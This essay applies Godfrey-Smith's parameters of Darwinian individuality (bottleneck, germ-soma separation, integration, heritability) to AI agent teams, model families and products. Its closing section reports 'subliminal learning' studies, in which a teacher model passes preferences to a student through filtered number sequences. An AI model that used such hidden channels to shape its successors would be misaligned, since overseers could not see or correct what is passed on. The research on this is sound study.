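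Two of the model's assumptions make this result easier to obtain. Every new collective is scaled up, so starting small carries no disadvantage. Founders also tend to be individuals whose preferences match the chosen bottleneck size, which keeps similar preferences together. Nitschke and colleagues also tried letting the bottleneck evolve in their own model. In their early results, the trait that controlled it evolved somewhat, but they could not rule out that this was a side effect of how the number of founders changes patch size. Ryan's model shows that a narrow bottleneck can evolve without anyone designing it, but not how often this happens in nature.

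He also notes that, among organisms whose cells have nuclei, complex bodies with several types of body cell and separate reproductive cells occur only in groups with a one-cell stage. This fits the idea that narrow bottlenecks allow complex wholes to evolve. But the causation could partly run the other way, since complicated development may work better from a single cell.

### Few founders or little information

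A link can be narrow because few founders pass through it or because little information does. The two often go together, but not always. A naked mole-rat colony averages about 80 members, and a single pair, often from two different colonies, can found a new one. Ryan counts this as a colony-level bottleneck, though a less extreme one than a single cell. Although there are only two founders, each is a complete mammal.

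In AI, too, the number of founders is separate from the amount of data they carry. A fertilized human egg has about six billion DNA letters, or about 1.5 gigabytes at two bits per letter. A checkpoint, or saved copy of a model's weights, takes up about 140 gigabytes if the model has 70 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. The checkpoint holds almost a hundred times as much data as the egg, but both are single founders. An agent team's configuration file may be only ten pages of text, or about 30 kilobytes.

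The configuration file can be so short because it only names the models the agents use. The provider supplies their weights, much as a cell supplies the machinery a virus lacks. The file's size therefore understates how much the new team starts with.

The number of founders determines how alike the parts are and how variation is divided within and between collectives. Whether a new generation starts fresh depends on how much of the developed whole is left behind. A candidate should score high if it has one founder and leaves most of the developed whole behind, and low if nearly everything passes through. The size of the founder's file does not matter in itself.

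### Scoring agent teams

An operator can relaunch a team from its configuration, relaunch it with some of the old team's notes, or copy the running team in full. Each method needs its own bottleneck score.

**A relaunch from one configuration file scores high on bottleneck.** The new team does not inherit the old agents' conversations, private notes or half-finished work, except for anything written into the file, so it has to learn its project from the beginning. A change to an instruction that all the agents share reaches the whole team at once, as a mutation in a fertilized egg reaches every cell. The planner and the reviewer have different instructions, but both come from the same file, just as nerve cells and skin cells develop from the same egg.

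The high score depends on the operator copying the configuration as a unit. Suppose a company keeps a library of separate role files, half of which contain a rule to test code before passing it on. If an operator builds each team from four randomly chosen files, each team has four founders. The variance in whether agents have the rule is then 0.0625 between teams and 0.1875 within them, so most teams contain a mixture, and comparing whole teams reveals little about whether the rule helps. If one shared file governs all four agents, the variance is 0.25 between teams and 0 within them. The number of founders is the number of independently chosen files, which may be smaller than the number of agents.

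**A relaunch with selected notes scores in the middle.** The old team might write a two-page summary of what it learned, and the new agents read it before they start. Most of the old team's history stays behind, but the new team doesn't have to rediscover everything, so this is a partial fresh start, like the aspen's. If the summary grows with every relaunch until it contains most of what the agents have recorded, the score should fall.

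**A fork with full memory scores low.** It copies everything, so the link doesn't narrow. Suppose the software duplicates the notes that agents consult most often and deletes the rest. Notes could then spread because agents consult them often, even if they make the team worse. A fork would pass these notes on, but a relaunch from the configuration would remove them. If one agent has developed a new habit, a fork also keeps it confined to that agent, like the mutation in the grapevine's outer layer, unless the other agents pick it up later.

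When a buffalo herd splits, each buffalo ends up in only one of the new herds, but forking an agent team puts a copy of every agent in both teams. Forking involves no random sampling, so the 1/N formula does not apply, and the offspring of two different teams differ as much as their parents did. Wide links made offspring resemble their parents less in the patch simulation, but forked teams can have wide links and still inherit reliably.

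Operators can also mix these methods, forking a team most of the time and occasionally going back to the configuration. If the simulation's result about rare single founders applies to AI teams, those occasional resets could have a disproportionate influence. It would therefore be useful to record how often a team is reset, as well as how much a typical launch carries over.

### Scoring model families and products

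**A new branch of a model family scores high on bottleneck when it starts from one checkpoint.** The old family may contain hundreds of variants, but only one founds the new branch. If half the old variants have a certain weakness, the new branch starts with that weakness in all of its models or in none. The branch then has to build up its own range of variants. The score stays high when developers make the founding checkpoint by merging several models, just as a fertilized egg has two parents but is still a single cell.

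This score applies to the branch, not to each fine-tuned model. A fine-tuned model starts with everything its parent learned in training, so there is no narrowing from a developed model to a simpler one. A model's individual weights don't reproduce on their own, so a bottleneck would have no competition among them to suppress. B therefore has little to measure in fine-tuning. A successor trained from random weights does start fresh, but then it is doubtful that the old model is its parent at all.

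**An AI product gets a middle score for bottleneck when its provider copies it to create a separate product.** A version for law firms might start with the original's model, instructions, tools and interface, but without its customers' saved conversations. The new product has one parent and leaves some of that parent's history behind, but most of its working parts arrive already developed. The score would be higher if the provider started the legal version from only a short set of instructions and rebuilt the rest. Ordinary updates get no score because they produce no offspring.

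## Germ-soma separation and integration: how the parts divide the work

About a trillion cells divide in a human body every day. *Individuals* quotes a calculation by the biologists Austin Burt and Robert Trivers that, at this rate, every possible change to a single DNA letter arises somewhere in the body hundreds of times a day. Germ-soma separation (G) keeps almost all of these changes from reaching the person's children, because only the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm pass their DNA on. Integration (I) concerns how the parts work together in everything other than reproduction.

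### Why a successful skin cell has no descendants in the next body

A mutation that arises in a skin cell dies with the body, however far it spreads through the skin. The germ cells carry almost identical copies of the skin cell's other genes, but those copies reach the next generation only if the body survives and reproduces. Selection therefore favours genes that make skin cells work well as skin. A gene that made skin cells compete with one another would tend to disappear along with the bodies it harmed. Confining reproduction to a few parts thus ties the success of all the others to the success of the whole.

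In an oak, by contrast, a mutation at a branch's growing tip can pass into the pollen and ovules the branch later makes. Godfrey-Smith says the branches of an old tree diverge in a strong evolutionary sense, since sex can combine the product of one branch's history with the product of another's.

The same contrast exists among insects. In a honey bee colony, the queen and drones reproduce and the workers don't, but many other bees have no such division. In *Multi-level selection of the individual organism*, Michod counts a separate germ line and the policing of cells that exploit the rest among the first functions that truly belong to a group of cells. In his models, genes for either function reduce selection within the group and make the group's fitness more heritable.

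The share of parts that can pass a change on to the next generation gives a rough measure of G, and a smaller share means a higher score. A buffalo herd scores zero because every healthy adult can pass changes on.

### How cells with no fitness can make a fit group

The single-celled alga *Chlamydomonas reinhardtii* swims with two whip-like flagella but has to absorb them before it can divide, so it can't swim and reproduce at the same time. Its relative *Volvox carteri* does both at once by using different cells. About 2,000 cells in each colony keep their flagella for life and never divide, while a few cells without flagella reproduce.

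Doulcier, Hammerschmidt and Bourrat (2022), in *Group Transformation*, explain a model of this specialization that Michod and others developed. It gives each cell a viability, v, for how well it survives, and a fecundity, b, for how well it reproduces. The cell's fitness is v × b, so a zero for either makes its fitness zero. The group's fitness is also viability times fecundity, and in one version of the model these are simply the averages for its cells. It follows that:

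group fitness = mean cell fitness − covariance of v and b

The covariance is the mean of the products v × b minus the product of the means of v and b. The mean of the products is the mean cell fitness, and the product of the means is the group fitness, so the equation is true by definition. The covariance is negative when the cells that are good at surviving are bad at reproducing, and the group is then fitter than its average cell. Michod named this the group covariance effect.

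Take a group of two specialists, one with v = 1 and b = 0 and the other with v = 0 and b = 1. Each has a fitness of zero. But the group's mean viability is 0.5 and its mean fecundity is 0.5, so its fitness is 0.25. Two other pairs make a useful comparison:

| The two cells (v, b) | Mean cell fitness | Covariance | Group fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
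| Generalists: (0.5, 0.5) twice | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| One good at both, one at neither: (1, 1) and (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All three groups are equally fit. The covariance effect explains how a group can do well when none of its cells could do so alone, but it does not show that specializing makes a group fitter. That depends on how much a cell's performance at each task drops when it divides its effort. If a generalist manages only 0.4 at each task, a group of two generalists has a fitness of 0.16, which is lower than that of the specialists. If a generalist manages 0.6 at each, the group's fitness is 0.36, which is higher.

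Doulcier and colleagues compare the division of labor between germ and soma with Adam Smith's pin factory, where dividing the work would be pointless if one worker could do every step as efficiently as the specialists. In the model, specializing is advantageous in large groups because a cell there that puts only a little effort into reproducing gets almost nothing for it.

### What the trade-off model leaves out

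Doulcier and colleagues consider the use of sums or averages perhaps the most controversial assumption in the model. Under this assumption, a cell can affect the group only through its own viability and fecundity. A swimming cell adds the same amount to the colony's total viability wherever it sits and however many other swimmers there are. Real bodies don't work this way, and neither do teams in which a reviewer is useless until someone has written something to review.

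The model also lets cells with zero fitness contribute to the group, which is puzzling because, under the usual assumptions about how populations grow, such cells would quickly die out or never exist. This makes sense if we read a reproductive cell's zero viability as its chance of surviving alone, a situation it is never in. A *Volvox* reproductive cell, for example, can't swim, but it doesn't need to because the other cells carry it.

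Biologists sometimes describe the change from generalists to specialists as a transfer of fitness from the cells to the group. Doulcier and colleagues treat this as a metaphor with limitations, and the table shows one. When the generalists become specialists, mean cell fitness falls from 0.25 to 0 but group fitness stays the same, so the group does not gain the fitness that the cells lose.

### Partners that need each other, and partners that don't

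At least ten species of goby, a small fish, share holes in the sand with shrimps. The goby and shrimp cooperate closely, but each has a complete body of its own, and they share little besides the hole. Each animal produces only its own kind, and Godfrey-Smith thinks it would be a stretch to say that the pair reproduces.

A lichen is much more integrated. It consists of a fungus and algae, or sometimes photosynthetic bacteria, growing together as one body. The fungus generally needs its photosynthetic partner or a good deal of nutritional help, but that partner can usually be found living alone too. Some lichens reproduce by shedding small packages that contain both partners, but even close integration does not guarantee that the partners reproduce together. The fungus may also release its own spores, which form a lichen only if they meet the right algae.

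A collective can also score higher than another on integration but lower on germ-soma separation, as the oak does compared with *Volvox carteri*. *Individuals* describes some sea anemones that live in mats, with reproductive members and "warriors" that fight neighbouring colonies. The members interact only with those near them, so the colony is only partly integrated despite its reproductive specialists.

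One way to measure dependence is to ask how well a part would do on its own. Michod uses the term "counterfactual fitness" for the fitness a cell would have if it left the group. As cells evolve into parts of an organism, their counterfactual fitness can fall to zero while their fitness within the group stays high. But a group can do well without being integrated. A herd of fast deer is fast only because its members are, and each would run just as fast alone.

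### Which parts of an AI system reproduce

A running copy of a model resembles a body cell in some ways. It answers questions or writes code, and when the session ends, whatever it worked out disappears unless someone saves it. A developer who makes a new model from an old one starts from the stored weights, so the weights file plays the part of the germ line.

A mutation changes the DNA of a skin cell, but running a model normally leaves its weights unchanged, so all the running copies have the same weights. They differ only in what they have read and written. The separation between running copies and stored weights therefore mostly prevents the spread of notes, habits and tricks, not of altered weights.

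For an agent team, G depends on who can change what the next team starts with. Suppose only the lead of a ten-agent team can edit the configuration file. If the reviewer finds a better way to check code, the next team will inherit it only if the lead adds it to that file. The team scores high because only one agent in ten can pass on changes directly. If all ten can edit the file, the team scores low, and an instruction can spread because one agent keeps adding it, whether or not it helps the team. A fork of the whole running team scores zero because it copies every agent, with no member reserved for reproduction.

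A high score also requires that agents can't easily reproduce outside the team. If operators often copy a popular programmer agent into other teams, its success no longer depends on the team it came from. Body cells can occasionally reproduce this way too, as in the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils, whose cells spread from one animal to another. Agents don't need an unusual mutation to do this, because an operator can copy one agent's role file as easily as the whole team's.

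Model families usually score lower than teams with a protected configuration. Developers often derive new variants from the base model, but they can fine-tune almost any variant whose weights they have. The family therefore resembles an oak, in which every branch can make acorns but some make many more than others, rather than a bee colony, whose workers are nearly always sterile. A middle score seems right for a family whose developers mostly return to the base model, and a low score for one whose developers build on whichever variant suits them.

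An AI product scores high on germ-soma separation if the provider keeps a master version and makes any new product, its offspring, from that. The product's conversations then do the work without contributing to the offspring. But if the provider collects the instructions of its most successful customers and builds them into a spin-off, some of those conversations have contributed to the offspring.

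### When models help to build their successors

Developers can also let running copies influence the next model's weights. If they train a successor on conversations with the current model, an unusual answer in one of them may affect the successor slightly. It is as if a few skin cells could pass some of their mutations to the eggs.

Models also work on their successors directly. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research and development that AI performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on these measurements, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in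 over 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

To get these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. The exact percentage is somewhat uncertain because Claude models made the ratings, but a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is large.

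Outside evidence also supports this. According to a summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

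These figures measure work, though, and working on the next generation is not the same as being its parent. Worker bees raise the queen's young but are not usually their parents. If Claude fixes a bug in the training software, the successor benefits but need not resemble the running copy that made the fix. But Claude may pass on some of its own ways of answering if it writes the examples that the successor learns from. The 26% figure includes both kinds of work, so it can't be used to estimate how far G has fallen.

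People also keep control of some of the most important steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that carry out well-defined research tasks at the company, while people set priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The running copies do more and more of the work of reproduction, but people still decide which models will have successors. This fits a high but falling score for G. A better estimate would require knowing how much of a successor's training data came from its predecessor's running copies, and how much difference those data made.

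### Testing integration by taking a member away

One can test how much an agent team depends on a member by removing that member and running the team again. Suppose a team solves 60 of 100 tasks with its reviewer but only 45 without it, a 25% drop in performance. If an ordinary agent takes over the reviewer's role and the team solves 57, the drop is only 5%, so the team needs someone to review its work but hardly needs this particular reviewer.

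A collective can be well integrated even if its parts are replaceable. Surgeons can replace a kidney, but the patient still can't live without one. We can remove an agent to test whether the whole depends on its role, and replace it with another to test how closely the other parts have come to fit the original agent.

Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, ran both tests on teams of four to six agents using the model GPT-5.4. The tasks covered office work, web research, programming and planning in the game Minecraft. Programming teams achieved little or nothing without their coder, and teams with a central coordinator failed when the researchers removed it. Other members added nothing, such as the second of two agents with the same role in the office team.

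Some agents made their team perform worse. When Lu and colleagues removed the office agent that seemed least helpful, success rose by 3.5 percentage points and the team used 26.5% fewer tokens, the units of text that models process. But in web research, removing the first agent lowered performance.

In teams with a coordinator, importance was concentrated in a few agents when agents were removed, but spread much more evenly when agents were given a different model instead. On the programming tasks, teams solved about 68% of the problems with one agent switched to another model and about 58% with all four switched. The roles mattered a great deal, but teams could still do most of the work after a change of model.

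Lu and colleagues also tried a shortcut, in which a model judged how the team would do without a given member, instead of running the reduced team. On the Minecraft tasks, these judgements were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the reduced team failed. Measuring how integrated a team is therefore requires running it with the member missing.

Even actually removing an agent can mislead if the team has spares. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* points out that when every agent has a clone, removing any one of them makes no difference, so every agent seems worthless.

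The Shapley value avoids this problem by averaging what an agent adds over all the orders in which the team could be assembled. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses it as its standard. If either of two clones can do a job worth 1, the first to join adds 1 and the second adds 0, so each gets 0.5 on average. A simpler precaution is to remove all agents with the same role together, just as one would have to remove both kidneys to learn what kidneys do.

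Studies of individual teams confirm how much the results vary. *PublicAgent* (2025) describes a system that answers questions from public data, with separate agents for clarifying the question, finding data, analysing them and writing a report. Judges compared the full system's reports with reports from versions missing one agent. Across five models, versions without the analysis agent lost 76% to 100% of the comparisons, and versions without the data-finding agent lost 79.5% to 98%.

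A stock-trading team in *Toward Expert Investment Teams* (2026) was less well composed, and it shows that an agent can have its own named role without contributing to the whole. Removing the agent that studied price patterns lowered returns relative to risk in four of five settings. But removing any one of four other specialists, including those that followed the news and the wider economy, raised them in all five settings.

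### When one agent does as well as a team

Removal tests compare a team with a smaller team, so they don't show whether the work needed a team at all. Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with four team designs in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), using nine models from three companies. In one design the agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. The other three had a coordinator, discussion among equals, or both. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, task and design, with the same tools and instructions and matched computing budgets.

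| Task | Success of a single agent | Success of the best team design | Relative change across the four designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% to +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | −19% to +2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | −15% to −2% |
| Minecraft planning | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70% to −39% |

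On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied greatly between tasks. In financial analysis, one agent could study news while another read company filings and a third looked at business operations. A coordinator then combined their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. A team might assign one agent to look up a recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the object, although only the third agent's work was necessary.

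Kim and colleagues also inferred a rule of thumb from their data: adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds at about 45% of the tasks. Yang and Shi tested the rule in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) on customer service for airlines, shops and telephone companies, with another model playing the customer. In their team, one agent planned and talked to the customer, another operated the database, and a third advised on company policy. They ran about 7,950 conversations with six models and capped how much text the team could generate.

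The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and industry that passed the checks, and tied in the other. Across the 12 combinations in the main analysis, it trailed by an average of 28 percentage points. Without the cap, the team at best tied, and it used 5.5 times as many tokens as a typical single agent.

However, this team had a serious flaw. Its planner never saw the descriptions of the tools that the database agent used. Of the planner's orders to change records, the database agent carried out only about a quarter exactly as written. Yang and Shi built a fix but did not run it on the full set of tests. Their results are strong evidence against this team and weaker evidence against customer service teams in general.

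The flawed team's planner couldn't access the database, and its database agent couldn't talk to the customer, so removing either would have stopped the service. By the removal test, the two depended on each other completely, yet one agent with both abilities did better. Natural selection would tend to eliminate a division of labour that made the whole so much worse, but a designer can impose one simply by withholding tools. High integration in an AI team therefore doesn't show that the team is well adapted, and a removal test should always come with a comparison against a single agent.

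Agents that serve different people are even harder to integrate. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) studied simulated users who shared things such as a budget or a group food order. In all four environments, the group did worse with a separate agent for each user than with one agent for everyone. A designated leader and clear priorities helped when the agents shared a budget. These agents are closer to the goby and the shrimp than to the parts of one body, since each serves its own user.

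Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) draws a related distinction. Agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, sending a defined request and getting back a defined result. They have more trouble working together as long-lived equals with separate goals and no clear hierarchy.

### A thousand agents and one proof

The largest example so far shows that agents can divide work well, but also that the team may depend little on most of them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The team received 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results that an earlier team had already proved. One lead agent had to split up the work, and the other 999 were helpers.

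Each agent ran on its own virtual machine without internet access. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. They submitted proofs to a shared file store, where a program checked them. If all the agents worked throughout, they spent a total of 28,700 hours, which would take one agent more than three years. Kim and colleagues tested small teams on tasks that a single agent could attempt in one session, so their results are weak evidence about a job of this size.

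The 999 helpers had the same role and ran the same model. Losing one would probably have made almost no difference, because another could claim its unfinished tasks. The team depended much more on the shared record. In the earlier project, agents lost track of what the others were doing and stopped working together effectively until they moved to a platform that showed which statements still needed proofs.

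The designers also built the team's boundary. A gateway outside the virtual machines handled all communication, and a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran. Outside help need not lower the score, just as a virus's dependence on cells does not. But each helper specialized only in its current task and could have done another's. The team was therefore much more like a large *Volvox* colony with a single lead than like an animal, which has dozens of kinds of cell.

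A middle score for integration (I) seems right for this team, and for most teams with real specialists and a coordinator. Teams whose agents work separately until a program collects their answers belong near zero, like a buffalo herd. A team would score close to 1 only if removing almost any role did serious damage, the members worked much less well with substitutes, and no single agent could match the whole team.

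### Integration in families and products

Model families score close to zero on integration. If a developer deletes a medical variant, the legal variant works as before. The two may share an ancestor and even a name, but neither supplies anything the other needs. A service that sends each question to the most suitable variant does make them work together, but that makes the service integrated, not the family.

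AI products are more like lichens. Their instructions, tools and interface can do very little without a model, much as a lichen's fungus can do little without its algae. The model can work without them, and the same model often runs in many other products at once. Removing one tool might disable only one feature, but removing the model would stop the whole product.

This supports a middle score for most products. A provider could refine the score by swapping in a model that is equally capable in general and changing nothing else. If the product works about as well as before, its parts are useful to one another but not closely matched. If it gets much worse, the instructions and tools have come to fit the old model in particular, and the product deserves a higher score.

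## Fidelity of inheritance: how far offspring collectives resemble their parents

Suppose an operator launches a hundred agent teams from one configuration file. Some teams will score higher than others, because language models' output is partly random. But if the operator keeps the ten best teams and launches the next hundred from their files, the new teams will do no better on average. All ten files are perfect copies of the original, so selection has no heritable differences to act on.

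Fidelity of inheritance (H) is how reliably offspring resemble their parents. Accurate copying, which concerns one parent and its offspring, is easily confused with heritability, which concerns a whole population whose members differ. Biologists estimate heritability by plotting each offspring's trait against its parent's and finding the slope of the best-fitting line. A slope of 1 means that parents ten points above average tend to have offspring ten points above average. A slope of 0 means that a parent's score does not help predict its offspring's.

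### The breeder's equation

Heritability matters because it predicts how much a population will change under selection:

response to selection = heritability × selection differential

The selection differential is how far the chosen parents exceed the population's average, and the response is how far the next generation's average exceeds that same average. Suppose agent teams solve 60 tasks out of 100 on average, and an operator copies only teams that average 70, so the selection differential is 10. The next generation gains 8 points and averages 68 if heritability is 0.8, but gains only 1 point if heritability is 0.1, because nine of the ten extra points came from luck or something else the teams didn't pass on.

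Heritability therefore matters as much as the strength of selection. Herron, Zamani-Dahaj and Ratcliff (2018) point out in *Trait heritability in major transitions* that research on how new kinds of individual evolve has nevertheless concentrated on selection.

When collectives reproduce by copying, heritability is also the share of the total variance that comes from inherited differences. If differences between configurations contribute a variance of 16 to the teams' scores and luck contributes 4, heritability is 16/20, or 0.8. If the operator then discards all the unusual configurations and the variance from configurations falls to 1, heritability drops to 1/5, or 0.2, although the software copies each file as exactly as before. Zamani-Dahaj, Burnetti and colleagues (2023), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Multicellular Heritability*, stress that heritability is a statistic about one trait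 in one population at one time, and that it is undefined in a uniform population.

Heritability can also be high when copying is inaccurate. Suppose every new team loses its parent's notes and scores five points lower as a result. No offspring matches its parent, but the slope is still 1, because the differences between parents are fully preserved among their offspring. Selecting parents ten points above average would produce a generation only five points above the old average. Anyone who measures H in AI systems should therefore report both the slope and the average change from parent to offspring.

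### Too many errors or too few

Selection can't build anything complex if copying errors destroy improvements faster than selection can spread them. Biologists call this an error catastrophe, and Dennett notes that the earliest replicating things must somehow have avoided it.

Copying errors can outweigh a selective advantage. Suppose one configuration leaves twice as many copies as its rivals, but its advantage depends on 100 instructions all being right. If each instruction has a 1% chance of an error at every copying, only about 37% of the copies are intact. The configuration then leaves about 0.73 intact copies for every copy a rival leaves, so its share shrinks. With an error rate of 0.1%, about 90% of the copies are intact, and the configuration nearly doubles its share while it is still rare.

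Computers rarely make errors when they copy a file, so this danger mainly affects teams that rewrite their own instructions. If each team summarizes the notes it inherited before passing them on, a useful rule can disappear within a few generations.

Fidelity can also be too high, as Queller notes in his review. If ten configurations compete and the software copies them all perfectly, the best one takes over and progress stops. Some teams will still outscore others by luck, but they have no inherited advantage to pass on. Animal breeders can reach a similar limit when they select for the same trait for many generations and use up the inherited variation. Godfrey-Smith gives the supply of variation its own parameter, V, so a population can score perfectly on H and very poorly on V.

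### Does complex evolution need replication?

Some heritability is enough for a trait to respond to selection. Height, for example, can evolve even if no two members of a population are ever exactly the same height, as long as offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others. Godfrey-Smith therefore rejects the view, held by Dawkins and others, that evolution by natural selection requires replicators, which are things that are copied with high fidelity.

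Sterelny accepts this but thinks it leaves out the role of accurate inheritance in building complex adaptations. A large random change to a working organism almost always makes it worse, while a small one has a reasonable chance of improving it. Complex adaptations therefore have to accumulate through small steps, and inheritance has to be accurate enough to preserve each step until the next. He adds the Williams-Dawkins Conjecture, his name for the claim that all feasible high-fidelity inheritance depends, directly or indirectly, on replication.

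Godfrey-Smith imagined a counterexample in which an organism uses its genes to make proteins, breaks the genes down, and then reconstructs them from the proteins before reproducing. No unbroken chain of DNA copies links parent and offspring. Sterelny replies that this is probably chemically impossible, and that the machinery for it would be even harder to evolve than the machinery for copying DNA. He suggests adding to the framework that high values of H depend on replication.

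Human culture is a harder case for him. He agrees that people can pass on skills accurately without replicating anything, but answers that this still depends indirectly on replication, because they do it with brains that evolved through genetic replication.

The two positions are mostly compatible. Godfrey-Smith is right about what selection requires to have any effect, and Sterelny has a good case about what it requires to produce something as complex as an eye. But Sterelny's conjecture is about mechanisms, whereas H measures how closely offspring resemble their parents. If H also required a particular mechanism, we could not use it to discover a high-fidelity system that works differently.

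Any computer can copy a file of weights, so exact replication is easy for AI. It is harder to determine how much of what makes a system successful is in that file.

### When a group inherits more than its members do

A group can have heritable traits because its members do. Suppose strains of yeast differ in cell size with a variance of 1, and random differences between cells of the same strain add a variance of 4. Cell size then has a heritability of 1/5, or 0.2. In clusters of 16 cells of one strain, the random differences partly cancel out, adding a variance of only 4/16, or 0.25, to the cluster's average cell size. The heritability of that average is therefore 1/1.25, or 0.8.

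Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues found this effect in snowflake yeast, which grows in branching clusters. Clusters with longer cells grow larger before they break apart. The researchers compared four strains and simulated populations with different mixtures of them. In nearly all the populations, cluster size was more heritable than cell shape, even though the mutations acted on cell shape. Herron and colleagues had predicted this. They also found that the advantage shrinks if clusters vary in cell number, and can shrink if clusters grow in different environments.

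However, a group trait can be heritable even if the group has no organization. Bourrat (2022), in *Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties*, uses the example of a herd of fast deer. If we trace each herd to its parent herd, fast herds have fast offspring herds, but only because fast deer have fast fawns. Even arbitrary groupings of deer could show this resemblance. A steep slope therefore doesn't show that a group passes on anything beyond what its members pass on individually.

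Communities with different kinds of members are more informative, because they have to pass on a combination. Doulcier, Lambert and colleagues (2020), in *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of nested Darwinian populations and the emergence of community-level heredity*, simulated 1,000 communities of red and blue cells. Fifteen cells drawn from a parent community founded each new one. In every generation, the program removed the 200 communities whose colour was furthest from purple, an even mix of red and blue.

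At first, purple communities seldom had purple offspring, because the founders were a small random sample and the red cells grew faster. Selection for colour kept some purple communities going, but only by constantly discarding those that weren't purple. When the program removed communities at random instead, purple disappeared in fewer than ten generations.

Over thousands of generations, the cells' evolution made this culling unnecessary. The cells began to grow fast enough to fill the available space, and competition then limited their growth. One colour grew to a steady level, and the other adjusted to it. By generation 9,000, a community that started with too much red or too much blue returned to purple as it grew. Doulcier and colleagues call this a developmental corrector because it resembles the way an embryo compensates for small disturbances.

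In a test without selection for colour or mutation, most of the evolved communities stayed close to purple, while the original ones soon became all red or all blue. With mutation on but still no selection for colour, the evolved communities kept their colour for more than 200 generations. A community's colour had come to depend on how its members interacted, and each new community inherited those interactions.

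This result also shows that communities can reproduce a trait accurately even when its heritability is low. In the evolved population, a community that happens to be too red has purple offspring, like every other community. The slope of offspring colour on parent colour should therefore be close to zero, although the communities reproduce the normal colour very reliably. Any remaining heritable differences are in how the cells interact.

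Rainey describes a laboratory version with red and green bacteria in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours, the experimenters chose 30 communities and started new ones from two samples of about 100 cells from each. After 35 rounds, the faster-growing green cells had taken over every community in the control group, where the experimenters chose at random. Mixed communities survived when they chose by colour.

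So far, this confirms only that selection can maintain a mixture. Rainey expects longer selection to favour interactions that improve inheritance. If one in ten offspring communities normally resembles its parent, a mutation that raises this to one in two will spread quickly, because communities with the mutation lose far fewer offspring in the next round.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) is the largest study of inheritance among AI models. It collected records of 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and linked each model to its parent if the developer had named one. One tree, which starts from an IBM model called Granite 3.1, has 147 members over five generations. Granite 3.1 had eighteen children, but only two of them had children of their own.

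Laufer and colleagues treated each model's metadata as its DNA, using short descriptions of such things as its licence, languages and task. They measured how similar these descriptions were between fine-tuned models with different degrees of kinship. Members of the same family were much more alike than random pairs, but siblings were more alike than parents and children.

Random copying errors would produce the opposite pattern. If each child had an independent 15% chance of changing a trait, 85% of children would match their parent, but only about 72% of sibling pairs would both have kept the parent's version. Siblings can be more alike than that only if they tend to change in the same direction. The study found many such trends:

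| Trait | How often or how much it changed | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | In 15% of parent-child pairs | From restrictive to more permissive licences |
| Task | In 23% of parent-child pairs | From basic text or speech processing towards generation and then classification |
| Languages | Children listed fewer than their parents | Towards English only |
| Documentation | Parents' was about twice as long | Towards shorter, often automatically generated text |

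These numbers are a poor measure of how faithfully models inherit abilities. A developer who uploads a fine-tuned model chooses its licence and writes its description, or lets software write it. The developer can completely change the description of a model that keeps nearly all its parent's abilities, or copy the parent's description after retraining the model heavily. The records also omit any parent that the developer didn't name.

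The study is better evidence about the people who make variants than about heritability. Many of them want similar changes, such as a smaller set of languages, so they alter different parents in similar ways. Children can differ from their parents in a regular way without heritability being low, as with the teams that all lose five points. To measure the heritability of an ability, researchers would have to give many parents and their fine-tuned children the same test and calculate the slope of the children's scores against their parents' scores.

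### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In distillation, a model called the student learns from text produced by another model, called the teacher. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that the student can learn more than the teacher's text contains, which they called subliminal learning.

The researchers instruct a model to love owls, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They filter the output so that only numbers remain, then train a fresh copy of the same model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, this student names owls more often than a control student trained on numbers from a model without the instruction.

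Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* and found that the effect is real but varies by trait and model. In Qwen2.5-7B, training on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump raised the share of answers naming him from about 0.06% to 78%. But students trained on numbers from teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals. Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait.

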